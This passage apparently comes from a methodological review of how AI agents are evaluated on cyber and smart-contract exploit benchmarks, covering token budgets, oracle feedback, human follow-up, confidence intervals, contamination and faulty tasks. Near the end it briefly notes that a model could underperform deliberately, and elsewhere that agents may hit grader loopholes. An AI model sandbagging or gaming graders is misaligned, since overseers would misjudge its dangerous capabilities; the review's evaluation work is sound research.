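The gains were small for different reasons. On the two software benchmarks, the usual budgets were already large. Performance on them rose by about 25% as the budget increased from one million to 10 million tokens, according to AISI. On HealthBench, agents gained almost nothing from more than 600 times the usual budget, so the number of tokens was probably not limiting them.

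On cyber tasks, most models were still improving when they reached the token limit. The researchers also analyzed earlier AISI results from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. All ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds on what they could do. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had stopped improving, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low level and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one.

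Longer thinking before each action does not always help. In Peng and colleagues' rerun of EVMbench's exploit tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 37.5% on its lowest reasoning setting, 16.7% on medium and 29.2% on the highest. Each score comes from one trial, so the order may be partly luck. Wijayadi and colleagues found that more reasoning helped Codex considerably. With reasoning turned off, it recovered six of 20 flaws and exploited none of the programs, at $2.33 per task. With maximum reasoning, it recovered 18 flaws and exploited five programs, at $31.42 per task. The five exploits were probably lucky, since the average for the repeated runs was well below that, but the increase in recovered flaws is too large to dismiss.

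### One long run or several short ones

Evaluators with a fixed number of tokens can use them for one long run or divide them among several short ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared one run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it.

At the largest budgets, using ten short runs raised the score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench. Agents answer these questions without tools, so each new attempt can reach an answer quickly. The gains were only 2.8 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and 6.3 points on TerminalBench, where agents run commands and build on earlier results.

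The comparison did not include the cyber tasks, but developing an exploit is much more like a TerminalBench task than like answering exam questions. On TerminalBench, ten short runs overtook one long run only when the total budget reached between 5 and 10 million tokens. Below that, each short run ended before the agent had made enough progress. Ten short attempts at a difficult exploit are therefore probably a poor substitute for one long attempt.

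The advantage of short runs was also smaller for newer models. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. Newer models seem better at noticing and correcting mistakes within a run, so they gain less from starting again.

### Feedback during a run

Oracle feedback tells the agent during a run whether its submission was correct. The same AISI study tested its effect by comparing two conditions, both of which allowed up to 999 submissions per run. In one, the agent learned only that the scaffold had saved its answer. In the other, it learned whether the answer was correct, and the run ended after the first correct one. If the run continued after a submission, agents in both conditions received the same invitation to improve the answer or try a different approach. The scaffold stopped a run if the agent kept submitting essentially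 the same answer.

Agents received credit if any submission was correct. The gains below are the percentage-point differences between success on the first submission and success on any submission.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with oracle feedback | Significant effect of feedback on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | Yes |
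| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | No |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | No |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | No |

A second submission improved scores on every benchmark, even when the agent was not told whether its first answer was correct. Feedback made a large difference only on Humanity's Last Exam. Without it, 98% of runs on that benchmark ended because the agent kept repeating an answer. An agent that knew its answer was wrong had a reason to look for another, and scores kept rising for about 13 submissions.

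Part of this gain may come from elimination, since an agent with several plausible answers can submit them one by one until the feedback confirms one. The researchers removed multiple-choice questions to limit guessing, but an open question may still have only a few plausible answers. Finding a working exploit this way is much harder, because the agent has to build each candidate.

Feedback may still have helped on the other three benchmarks, even though it had no significant effect there. The FrontierMath set had only 12 tasks, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. On TerminalBench, feedback may have saved effort, since agents achieved 90% of their total gain within five submissions with feedback but needed 14 without it.

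AISI's cyber tests cannot measure the effect of feedback because every agent in them had oracle feedback. The finding that some tasks need more than 10 million tokens also appears to come from runs with oracle feedback. An agent without feedback might stop earlier and gain less from a large budget.

How much oracle feedback helps an agent with exploits probably depends on what the agent can already observe. In EVMbench's exploit mode, agents can check balances themselves, so they would often learn nothing new from a grader's message. Feedback might have helped more on AgentXploit-Bench, where Codex wrongly declared many runs finished and a simple "not yet" could have kept it going.

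Several exploit tests, including Gervais and Zhou's system and ExploitBench, have given feedback to every agent. No published test appears to compare exploit success on the same tasks with and without oracle feedback. AISI's design would work well for this comparison because evaluators would only have to replace the verdict with a neutral acknowledgment in half of the runs.

### Follow-up by a person

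A person can give an agent more feedback than a verdict. Peng and colleagues suggest that auditors share their knowledge of an application with the agent and ask it further questions about suspicious findings. Their evidence is the EVMbench hint experiment, but the hints in it were fixed, and nobody responded to what the agent did with them.

Tests with fixed hints may overstate the value of follow-up, because an auditor who is still looking for the flaw can send the agent in the wrong direction. They may also understate it, because a person watching the agent can correct mistakes that the hint writers did not expect.

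The closest test of live help is *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026), a study of a 24-hour capture-the-flag security contest at a university, with 17 new challenges. In the same study, autonomous agents had up to three attempts at each challenge. The best agent solved 12 and earned 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams.

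The agent's developers then returned to the five challenges it had failed. They watched it work and stepped in occasionally, and it solved two more. The extra 800 points put it in first place. It must have solved one easy challenge and one medium one, since challenges were worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points.

In one of these cases, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a display, which the test environment did not have. A person told it to study the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested that it look at more of the program. Only some of this help was guidance about the problem, because the blocked file was a fault in the test set-up that an evaluator could have fixed before the first run.

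Two solutions out of five is also a very small result, and Tang and colleagues did not test the agent with the same extra time but no help. The agent might have solved one of the challenges alone on a fourth attempt. Bakker and Hastings (2025) report a similar result in *Autonomous Penetration Testing* for the older GPT-4o, which solved 18 of 25 beginner-level challenges unaided and two more after small hints. When people help only with tasks that an agent has failed, the total can only rise, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

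Help from people was not always useful in the contest. The 41 participants had a chat assistant that used the same Claude models as the autonomous agents, yet the best agents outscored most human teams. Participants often pasted in a whole challenge with little more than a request to solve it. Inexperienced participants sometimes repeated the request in the same conversation, hoping for a better answer. This worked 13% of the time, compared with 27% for their tasks overall. They may have done this mostly on hard challenges, but these were also not fresh attempts, because the earlier failed answers were still in the conversation.

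People with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of their tasks. The value of follow-up therefore depends on who provides it, and results from a study with experts may be a poor guide to what a beginner could achieve with the same agent.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, ran a larger trial of penetration testing, in which people try to break into a network with its owner's permission. They paired 40 participants by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair access to Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself.

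| | People alone | People with the agent | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Runs with a finding on an internal machine | 3 | 13 | 0 |

The agent alone scored higher than the average person who used it, but it found nothing on the machines deeper in the network, where 13 of the 20 people using the agent found something. Yu and colleagues conclude that deeper attacks remained difficult without human involvement. One run of the agent alone is weak evidence for this. Seven of the 20 people also failed to reach an internal machine, so a single failure would not be surprising even if the agent alone succeeded as often as they did.

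The trial's design was also wrong for measuring how much a person's follow-up helps an agent. It randomized whether people had an agent, which measures how much the agent helps the person. Measuring the effect of follow-up would have required many runs of the agent alone.

Its records are still useful for describing how people supervise an agent. Yu and colleagues classified 1,131 interventions, some in more than one category. In 48%, the person told the agent what to do next, and in 17% the person gave it information, which is the help that Peng and colleagues emphasize. In 21%, the person restricted or stopped the agent, often to keep it within the permitted part of the network, so human follow-up can hinder an agent as well as help it.

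Agents could also ask for help themselves. AM-Bench only estimates how much answers to their questions would help, and its tasks did not involve exploits.

None of these studies measures how live follow-up changes exploit success on a fixed set of flaws. A suitable experiment would compare an agent helped by experts who do not know the answers with the same agent working alone, given equal time, tokens and attempts. In a third group, the agent could receive only a standard message to continue whenever it stops. Without that group, researchers could credit expert advice for gains that came from prompting the agent to keep working.

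### When one success is enough

Success at k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Critics can reasonably object that this overstates the agent's reliability. Whether the objection holds depends on what the user can do with a mix of successes and failures.

A thief needs only one working attack and can easily recognize it, because it brings in money. If the thief can test attacks on a private copy of the blockchain, failed attempts use up only computing time. Success at k is then a fair measure of the threat, if k matches the number of attempts the thief has the computing time to make.

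When an agent has to make every attempt on the live system, a failed attempt may alert the owner, who can fix the flaw or shut the system down before the next one. The success rate on the first attempt is then more informative than the success rate within ten attempts.

If an auditor receives ten reports of possible flaws and only one is right, someone has to check them all to find out which. Success at k would still count this as a complete success, because it doesn't measure the work of checking. It is therefore a much better measure for exploits, which users can test by running them, than for written audit reports.

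Oracle feedback raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 25.2 points, but only someone who already knows the answers can provide it, and that person has no need to ask the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes oracle feedback as most realistic where something outside the model can check the result, such as by running the code.

Without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks when only the first or last submission counted. The drop was largest on HealthBench because agents often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents usually kept a correct answer once they had it. Counting any correct submission can therefore credit successes that neither the agent nor its user would have recognized.

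More attempts also give graders more chances to accept a wrong answer. Peng and colleagues measured a 2.5% rate of wrongly accepted reports for EVMbench's judge. At that rate, ten incorrect reports on the same flaw would have a 22% chance of earning credit at least once if the errors were independent. Exploit graders that check account balances should be much less vulnerable, but more attempts would still make an agent more likely to hit a loophole in one.

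In Wijayadi and colleagues' repeated runs, Codex exploited 25% of the programs at least once in three runs, but no program in all three. The at-least-once rate matters more to someone defending against an attacker who has time to retry, while the every-run rate matters more to a security team that wants to run the agent once and trust the result.

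## How much of a measured gain could be chance or test set-up

An agent's results vary from run to run, so some of the gain after a hint may be luck. Luck matters most on small tests, such as EVMbench's exploit mode, which has only 24 vulnerabilities. The set-up and errors in the test itself can also change scores.

### The range around each score

A score on 24 flaws is an estimate of how often the agent would succeed on similar flaws. A 95% confidence interval is a range around that estimate, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate in about 95% of tests. The textbook method, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), works badly on small tests. For GPT-5.2's 23 points out of 24, it gives a range of 88% to 104%, although a success rate can't exceed 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative for tests with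 fewer than a few hundred items.

The Wilson interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of flaws, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula moves the middle of the range toward 50%, more so when n is small, and keeps both ends between 0% and 100%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with 30 cases and a rate of 88%, where the textbook range is 76% to nearly 100% and the Wilson range is 72% to 96%.

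If EVMbench's exploit scores were shares of 24 independent flaws, the intervals would be:

| Help given to GPT-5.2 | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 43% to 79% |
| Mechanism-level hints | 76.4% | 57% to 89% |
| Mechanism-level and grading-level hints | 95.8% | 80% to 99% |

The ranges for no hints and both hints are separated by only a small gap. The range for mechanism-level hints overlaps heavily with the other two, so these figures alone are weak evidence that adding either hint helped.

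The intervals are rough, partly because the formula assumes that each flaw is either solved or unsolved, while EVMbench gives partial credit. Partial scores vary less than all-or-nothing scores with the same average, so the ranges in the table are slightly too wide.

A more serious problem is that the 24 flaws belong to only 16 tasks. An agent that misunderstands an application may miss every flaw in it, so flaws in the same task are not independent evidence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related items. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, clustered errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. If EVMbench had only 16 independent results, the intervals would overlap, at about 39% to 82% without hints and 74% to 99% with both kinds of hint.

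Peng and colleagues don't report how many runs the hint experiment used. An average over several runs would be less affected by chance than a single run, but it would still cover only 24 flaws.

### Comparing the same flaws

In the hint experiment, GPT-5.2 attempted the same flaws with and without hints. Separate intervals for the two scores don't account for this. Some flaws are easier than others, which affects both scores. A paired comparison removes much of that variation by looking at how the result for each flaw changed.

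McNemar's test, a common paired method, counts only the flaws whose result changed. If a hint had no effect, a change from failure to success would be as likely as a change from success to failure. A very uneven split is therefore evidence that the hint had an effect. *LatentMD* (2026), a study of formatting errors in AI-written text, uses Wilson intervals for individual scores and McNemar tests to compare two versions of the same prompt.

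The published accounts of EVMbench don't give GPT-5.2's result for each flaw, but the totals limit the possibilities. With both kinds of hint, it missed only one point. If every flaw were simply solved or unsolved, the agent either gained eight flaws and lost none, or gained nine and lost one. The same reasoning gives a range for each step, after rounding 18.33 points to 18:

| Comparison | Net gain in flaws | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the hints had no effect |
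|---|---|---|
| No hints to mechanism-level hints | 3 | 25% to 61% |
| Mechanism-level hints to both | 5 | 6% to 13% |
| No hints to both | 8 | 0.8% to 2.1% |

Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the full gain of 33.3 percentage points, but it could plausibly explain the mechanism-level step. The evidence for the grading-level step is stronger but still falls short of the usual 5% threshold. The two steps differ by only 1.33 points out of 24, so the experiment is too small to show which kind of hint helped more.

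On a test like this, a hint has to change at least six results in the same direction to pass the 5% threshold. With 24 flaws, that is a change of 25 percentage points, so the test would often miss a smaller but real effect. Flaws that share a task also weaken the evidence. If the eight gained flaws came from only five tasks, and the flaws in each task were always gained together, the p-value in the table would rise from 0.8% to about 6%.

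Results for individual tasks can also show where hints might have helped. One exploit task, built on a contract called Curves, has three flaws to exploit and is worth three points. None of the 15 agent configurations that Peng and colleagues tested without hints earned more than 0.93 points on it. GPT-5.2 missed only one point on the whole test when it had both kinds of hint, so it must have earned at least two on Curves. The hints may have made the difference, but confirming that would require GPT-5.2's original unaided score on Curves.

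### How much scores vary between runs

Evaluators need repeated runs to tell whether an agent exploited a flaw because of the hint or because it happened to have a good run, which pairing can't show. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. An agent's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they counted. The standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, was above 1.5 points even at the setting meant to minimize randomness in a model's choice of words.

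Scores vary more by chance when a test has fewer tasks. If individual exploit tasks varied as much from run to run as the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on those problems would correspond to about 7 points on 24 flaws, and about 10 points for the difference between two scores. The mechanism-level gain of 13.9 points would then be only 1.4 standard deviations, while the full gain would be more than three. This estimate is rough because exploit tasks may vary more or less than software problems.

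Gao and colleagues' results give another measure of this variation, because three of their agent configurations never opened the skills library. With the library available, Claude Opus 4.8 still found two more flaws than without it, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro found two fewer in Codex and three fewer in Claude Code. The agents did see the skills' names and short descriptions, which may have had some influence, but the changes were probably mostly chance. It is therefore hard to tell whether a hint helped if an agent finds only two or three more flaws in detect mode.

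Averaging several runs reduces this noise, and pairing reduces the variation caused by differences in difficulty. In an example in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), the standard error is four percentage points with pairing alone and one or two with both methods. But extra runs can't make up for having too few flaws. A thousand runs on 24 flaws would give a very precise score for those flaws and still leave doubt about others.

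### Set-up effects as large as hint effects

The unaided score of 62.5% did not hold up when Peng and colleagues repeated the exploit test. They ran GPT-5.2 in Codex at four reasoning settings:

| Reasoning setting | Exploit score without hints |
|---|---|
| Low | 37.5% |
| Medium | 16.7% |
| High | 23.6% |
| Extra high | 29.2% |

The best of the four scores is 25 points below the original, almost twice the mechanism-level gain. The worst is 45.8 points below it, more than the gain from both kinds of hint. Both tests used the same flaws, so the choice of flaws can't explain the gap. Chance could explain one low score, but it is unlikely to explain all four.

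The effect of the reasoning setting is less clear. The scores differ by up to 20.8 points, but they fall and then rise as the setting increases. Peng and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 may overthink simple attacks, but this wouldn't explain why it did worst on the medium setting. Luck may account for much of the pattern. On detection, GPT-5.2 improved slightly with more reasoning, from 24.2% to 28.3%, while GPT-5.3-Codex did best on its lowest setting.

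Peng and colleagues also compared scaffolds, but only on detection. They ran three models in their makers' own scaffolds and in OpenCode:

| Model and reasoning setting | Maker's scaffold | OpenCode | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.8% | 35.8% | +5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 29.2% | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, low | 27.5% | 29.2% | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium | 21.7% | 24.2% | +2.5 |
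| GPT-5.3-Codex, high | 22.5% | 27.5% | +5.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, extra high | 25.0% | 23.3% | −1.7 |

OpenCode did better in five of the six comparisons, but the differences are only two to six flaws out of 120. Even if the scaffolds were equally good, one or the other would win at least five of six comparisons about 22% of the time. Four of the six also use the same model. Gao and colleagues later ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode without the skills library, and it found 32, 34 and 34 flaws. These results suggest that the choice among established scaffolds has a modest effect on detection, but they don't show how much it affects exploit success.

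When Peng and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro custom tools, its detection score rose from 35.0% to 37.5%, but its exploit score fell from 32.0% to 20.8%. Both changes come from single trials, so the tools may not have caused either one.

Scaffold effects can be much larger on other kinds of task. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on a benchmark of general-assistant tasks, such as searching the web and reading files. Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder tasks differed by 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold. That figure excludes runs affected by a software defect, and the difference is 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools, which may explain some of the 28 points. GPT-5.5's score varied much less, by four points on the easier tasks and six on the harder ones. Starace had predicted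 that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results didn't follow that pattern.

Using the same scaffold, tools and reasoning setting for aided and unaided runs protects a hint experiment from most of these problems. A poor scaffold may then lower both scores without creating a false gain, but the size of the gain may still depend on the set-up. For example, a hint that identifies the right function might help an agent with poor search tools far more than an agent that would have found the function anyway. Evaluators could check this by repeating the experiment in a second scaffold.

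Peng and colleagues' rerun relied mostly on single trials and has no confidence intervals. The researchers accessed models through an intermediary, OpenRouter. They have no evidence that it supplied the wrong models, but they couldn't rule that out, and they cite work on unofficial resellers in which performance differed by up to 47% from the makers' own services. Some agents may also have failed because they ran out of time. The rerun is good evidence that GPT-5.2's score depends heavily on the test conditions, but not that the original 62.5% was wrong.

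A model that declines a task scores as if it could not do it, so refusals can make any of these scores too low.

### Contamination

Blocking internet access during a test can't remove what a model learned in training. OpenZeppelin reports that the training data of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 extends to May 2025, so both models, like GPT-5.2, were probably trained on many of the audit reports behind EVMbench. Models released after February 2026 may also have been trained on the tasks themselves, because OpenAI published them.

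An agent may have seen a report without remembering it well enough to exploit the flaw. Comparing scores on old and new flaws can help check for memorization, but the flaws may differ in other ways. In Peng and colleagues' tests, seven of eight agents detected a larger share of the 22 recent thefts than of EVMbench's older flaws. Memorization would tend to produce the opposite result. The most likely explanation is that the recent cases were easier to detect, since each had a single flaw that someone had already exploited. The comparison therefore can't show how much memorization helped on EVMbench.

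A better test would repeat the hint experiment on old and new flaws of similar difficulty. If the gain from a hint differed between the groups, contamination would be a plausible explanation. EVMbench is poorly suited to this test because only about four of its 40 audits are from August 2025 or later.

### Disputed flaws in EVMbench

OpenZeppelin focused on audits from after August 2025 because models were least likely to have memorized them. It found four flaws there that it considers invalid, all in code for the Tempo blockchain. According to OpenZeppelin, two of the attacks would fail because the programming language automatically cancels a transaction when a subtraction goes below zero. Another relies on reusing a signed payment on a second blockchain, but the signature is valid on only one. The last requires a second refund, which the contract already blocks. OpenZeppelin reviewed only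 part of the benchmark, so other flaws in it may also be invalid.

This conflicts with Yukseloglu's (2026) statement in Paradigm's announcement, *EVMbench*, that every task has an answer key to verify that it is solvable. OpenZeppelin argues that a demonstration can be misleading. One demonstration it examined checks a balance before the contract has updated it, and another assumes an older version of the language. Running each attack to the end and checking whether any money moved would resolve most of the disagreement.

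Neither OpenAI nor Paradigm appears to have replied publicly to the four objections. The reduction from 120 flaws to 117 may be a partial correction, but OpenAI did not say in its announcement which flaws it removed. Gao and colleagues were still using the 120-flaw version in September 2026.

The four disputed flaws are worth up to 3.3 percentage points in detect mode, enough to change the order of agents with similar scores. Their effect on the exploit results is probably small. GPT-5.2 earned 23 of the 24 exploit points with both kinds of hint, so if the grader worked correctly, at most one point was impossible to earn. With hints, GPT-5.2 also seems to have exploited the flaw that OpenAI apparently removed from exploit mode. If that flaw was among the disputed four, either OpenZeppelin was wrong about it or the grader gave credit for something else.

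If a benchmark lists a flaw that does not exist, the effect on hinted scores depends on the mode. In exploit mode, the attack should fail with or without a hint, which lowers both scores. In detect mode, the judge only checks whether the agent's report matches the expected flaw, so a hint describing the nonexistent flaw could raise the score by giving the agent credit for repeating the benchmark's mistake.

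### Faulty materials in CyberGym

Larger benchmarks reduce the effect of chance, but they can contain many more faulty tasks. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) compared the description, crash record, patch and program versions for all 1,507 tasks in CyberGym. They found inconsistencies in 338 tasks (22.4%). In 205 of these, the supposedly repaired program still contained a flaw that fit the description. In another 110, the description and the patch both concerned a different flaw from the one in the crash record.

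Faults in the test set-up can produce both false successes and false failures. The grader compares a vulnerable version of a program with a repaired one. If the two versions differ by several repairs, an agent can earn credit by triggering the wrong flaw. An agent can also trigger the right flaw and get no credit, because an incomplete repair leaves the repaired version vulnerable too.

Ding and Wu found that the model GLM-5.3, in one full run with the standard level 1 descriptions, passed 85.3% of the tasks under the usual rule but 78.8% when they also required evidence that it had triggered the intended flaw. Of the 99 passes they removed, 89 appeared to involve a different flaw and ten had too little evidence to tell. Another 20 inputs appeared to trigger the intended flaw but failed because they crashed both versions.

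A language model made many of these judgments, and nobody has independently checked its verdicts on the agent's inputs. The evidence that materials were faulty is somewhat better. Reviewers who could not see the original labels checked 90 of the 1,400 tasks on which two rounds of AI review had agreed. Their checks led to corrections in only two tasks, both of which turned out to have consistent materials.

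The faults also make CyberGym's information levels harder to interpret. In 124 tasks, the level 1 description is misleading or points to the wrong flaw, so agents may score low at that level because the information is bad, not because they can't use good information. The crash record at level 2 can reveal the mistake, so some of the gain from level 1 to level 2 may come from correcting a bad hint. That would make the crash record look more useful than it would be with an accurate description.

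## When an aided score counts as the agent's capability

GPT-5.2 scored 62.5% on EVMbench's exploit tasks without hints and 95.8% with both kinds of hints. The two scores would still be very different even if chance and faulty tasks played no part. Which score describes the model's capability depends on what "can" means when we say a model can do something, and on who is using the model.

### What it means for a model to have a capability

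In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) start from an old idea about human abilities, that a person can do something if they would succeed when they tried. They say a model has a capability if there are some conditions, including its instructions and scaffold, in which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. A model counts as trying to do a task if that is the best explanation of its output, whether or not it has intentions.

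Their simplest example is a user who tells a model to answer "57" to every question and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers correctly, but it isn't adding, because it would still answer 57 if the user changed 23 to 24. A model that was adding would change its answer when the numbers changed and keep it when the user only reworded the question.

The same check can separate help from a leaked answer. An agent that copies an attack from an answer key may fail after a small change to the contract, as happened when Peng, Huang and colleagues altered their cases. If the agent knows only which mechanism is broken, it still has to work out an attack on the contract it is given.

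Harding and Sharadin also distinguish help that gets a model to try the right task, as showing it a few solved examples can, from help that makes it more likely to succeed once it tries, as having it reason step by step does. If EVMbench's grading-level hints only clarified the goal, they were the first kind of help, and the score with them is the fairer measure of what GPT-5.2 could do. A mechanism-level hint supplies part of the solution, so the score with it is a good measure of the narrower capability of exploiting a flaw that someone has already described.

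### The lower-bound argument

An unaided score can look like a safe minimum. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's capability is what it can do with the best help that its users could realistically give it.
2. Real users can give it help that the evaluators withheld.
3. Therefore, its capability is at least as high as its unaided score.

The argument's definition of capability is close to Harding and Sharadin's, since success under one feasible set of conditions is enough. But it sets no minimum success rate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates tasks on which a model has practically no chance of success within a given computing budget from tasks on which its chance exceeds a chosen threshold. An agent that exploits a contract in one run out of 20 may fit neither category. Harding and Sharadin let the threshold depend on the capability, because even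 one success can be concerning if the capability is harmful.

An unaided score can be higher than a real user would get, because even "unaided" tests give agents information and resources that a user may lack. Agents in EVMbench's exploit mode know that the contract they are given can be drained, while a thief looking through thousands of contracts does not know which are vulnerable. SCONE-bench's agents started with a million units of the chain's currency.

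Extra help can also lower an agent's score. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026), coding agents received various kinds of help while they repaired programs. They solved more tasks with help in 13 of 36 comparisons and fewer in seven, though never by more than two tasks. This weakens the argument only slightly, because a user who can recognize a successful attack can run the agent with and without help and keep the better result.

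The argument also depends on the score being correct and the test resembling the work the agent will do. The agent's true success rate may be lower than the score if the grader counts failed attacks as successes or if evaluators chose unusually easy flaws.

Answers in the training data are a more complicated case. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who has memorized which vases in a collection are genuine. He can't detect forgeries in general, but he could still be useful to an auctioneer who sells only those vases. Similarly, an agent that has memorized an audit report might be able to exploit an unrepaired copy of the same contract. Its score could be a reasonable lower bound on its ability to exploit old contracts, but almost no evidence of its ability to exploit new ones.

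Finally, a measured score depends partly on luck. GPT-5.2's 62.5% has a rough confidence interval of 43% to 79%, so 43% is a safer minimum than 62.5%. That minimum applies only to similar flaws under similar conditions.

### The elicitation gap

The lower-bound argument is right that a low score can hide a much greater ability. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) traces the idea of an elicitation gap to AISI, Apollo Research and METR, which all test AI models. Apollo Research observed that models often fail without tools or a scaffold and succeed once they have them.

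Small shortfalls can add up. If a test is slightly inadequate in nine ways, and each independently lowers the model's performance by 5%, the model will show only 63% of what it could do. At 10% each, it will show 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that real effects are not independent because, for instance, a larger computing budget can partly make up for a poor scaffold.

METR (2024) advised evaluators who have several versions of a model or scaffold to use the one that performs best. For a fair comparison between models, Harding and Sharadin similarly recommend giving each model the conditions in which it does best, because identical instructions may suit one model better than another. They exclude conditions in which a model merely repeats an answer it has received.

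An aided score is not an upper bound either. METR (2026) describes a model's ability as a curve of its score against the money, tokens or time spent on a task. One score at a reasonable budget is a good summary if the curve has flattened, but a poor guide to what more spending could achieve if the curve is still rising. Better hints could raise a score in the same way.

METR also recommends telling agents their budget and how evaluators will score them, because both can affect an agent's strategy. By this standard, some of the information in a grading-level hint belongs in an ordinary test.

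A low score can also reflect what a model is inclined to do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) distinguishes capabilities from propensities, a model's behavioral tendencies. An agent that declines to attack a contract may still be able to do it. A model could also underperform deliberately, and then even its aided score might be far below its real ability.

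### How one benchmark can understate and overstate capability

Peng and colleagues make two criticisms of exploit tests that seem to conflict. They argue that single runs leave out auditors' guidance, which suggests that the scores are too low. They also argue that curated benchmarks overestimate what agents can do in the real world, as the agents' failures on recent thefts suggest. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) uses the term "capability overstatement" for a similar problem, in which a benchmark score suggests an ability that closer examination does not find.

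Both criticisms can be true of the same benchmark, because one is about how much help the agent had and the other is about which tasks it faced. EVMbench selected 24 of its 120 flaws for exploit mode. GPT-5.2 earned 15 points on those 24 without hints and 23 with both kinds of hint, so the unaided score understated what it could do on them with help.

Suppose that GPT-5.2 could exploit none of the other 96 flaws, even with hints. Over all 120, it would have scored 12.5% unaided and 19.2% with hints. The published 62.5% would be too low for the selected flaws and far too high for the full set. If GPT-5.2 could exploit all 96 with hints, its aided score would be 99.2%. Nobody has published results for those flaws in exploit mode, so the size of the overstatement is unknown.

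The failures on recent thefts don't settle it either, because those agents had no hints and might have done better with an auditor's guidance.

### Three kinds of user

Users normally know what they want the agent to achieve, so any test should state the goal clearly. It should include a hint about the flaw only if the user could have known what the hint reveals.

Once a company has patched a flaw and published the details, anyone can learn how the flaw works and attack customers who have not updated. The relevant score is therefore the one with a mechanism-level hint, provided the hint reveals no more than the public information does. In 2024, GPT-4's success rate on such flaws was 87% with the public description and 7% without it, so the unaided score would have greatly understated its capability.

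CyberBinGym is a closer match for attackers who have only the old and new versions of the company's program. Codex with GPT-5.6 exploited 20% of the vulnerable programs when it had both versions. EVMbench's 76.4% is less useful for estimating this threat, because its hints may be more helpful than a typical public notice. The time limit also matters, because an attack that takes an agent three weeks is much less dangerous if most customers update within two.

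When nobody knows about a flaw, no attacker can get a hint from the answer key, so the unaided score is the relevant one. In a strict test, evaluators also wouldn't tell the agent that the program has a flaw. Xiao and colleagues met this condition when their agents searched contracts with no known flaws.

An unaided test can still include a large budget, a good scaffold and general advice, since an attacker could have all of these. The advice is fair only if its writers did not use the answers. Park and Gleason used the answers to write their advice, so their guided runs aren't evidence about unknown flaws.

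The score with a mechanism-level hint is still useful as a warning. If agents can already exploit most flaws that someone describes to them, they could become much more dangerous just by getting better at finding flaws.

An auditor who knows the client's program can provide application context, meaning knowledge of how the program is supposed to work, but doesn't yet know which mechanism is broken. The relevant score is therefore one measured with application context and follow-up questions. EVMbench does not include that score, and its mechanism-level hints give away what the auditor is trying to discover.

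Two of EVMbench's detection tasks suggest how an auditor might help. One involves a digital wallet that identifies its owners by their position in a list. An instruction to remove an owner on one blockchain could also take effect on another, where it might remove a different person in the same position. Peng and colleagues found that only one of 26 agent configurations noticed the problem. An auditor who didn't know about the flaw could still have told the agents that the lists can differ between blockchains.

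In the other task, none of the 26 configurations found either of the two flaws, and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the feature involved in one flaw as secure. A skeptical question from an auditor might have led it to re-examine that feature, but nobody has tested this.

A success in such a test would be the joint result of the auditor and the agent. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it. For example, a model might be unable to create malicious software by itself, but an inexperienced programmer could create it with the model's help. A trial like Yu and colleagues', but with auditors, could measure how much the agent contributes.

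### Measuring how much help an agent needs

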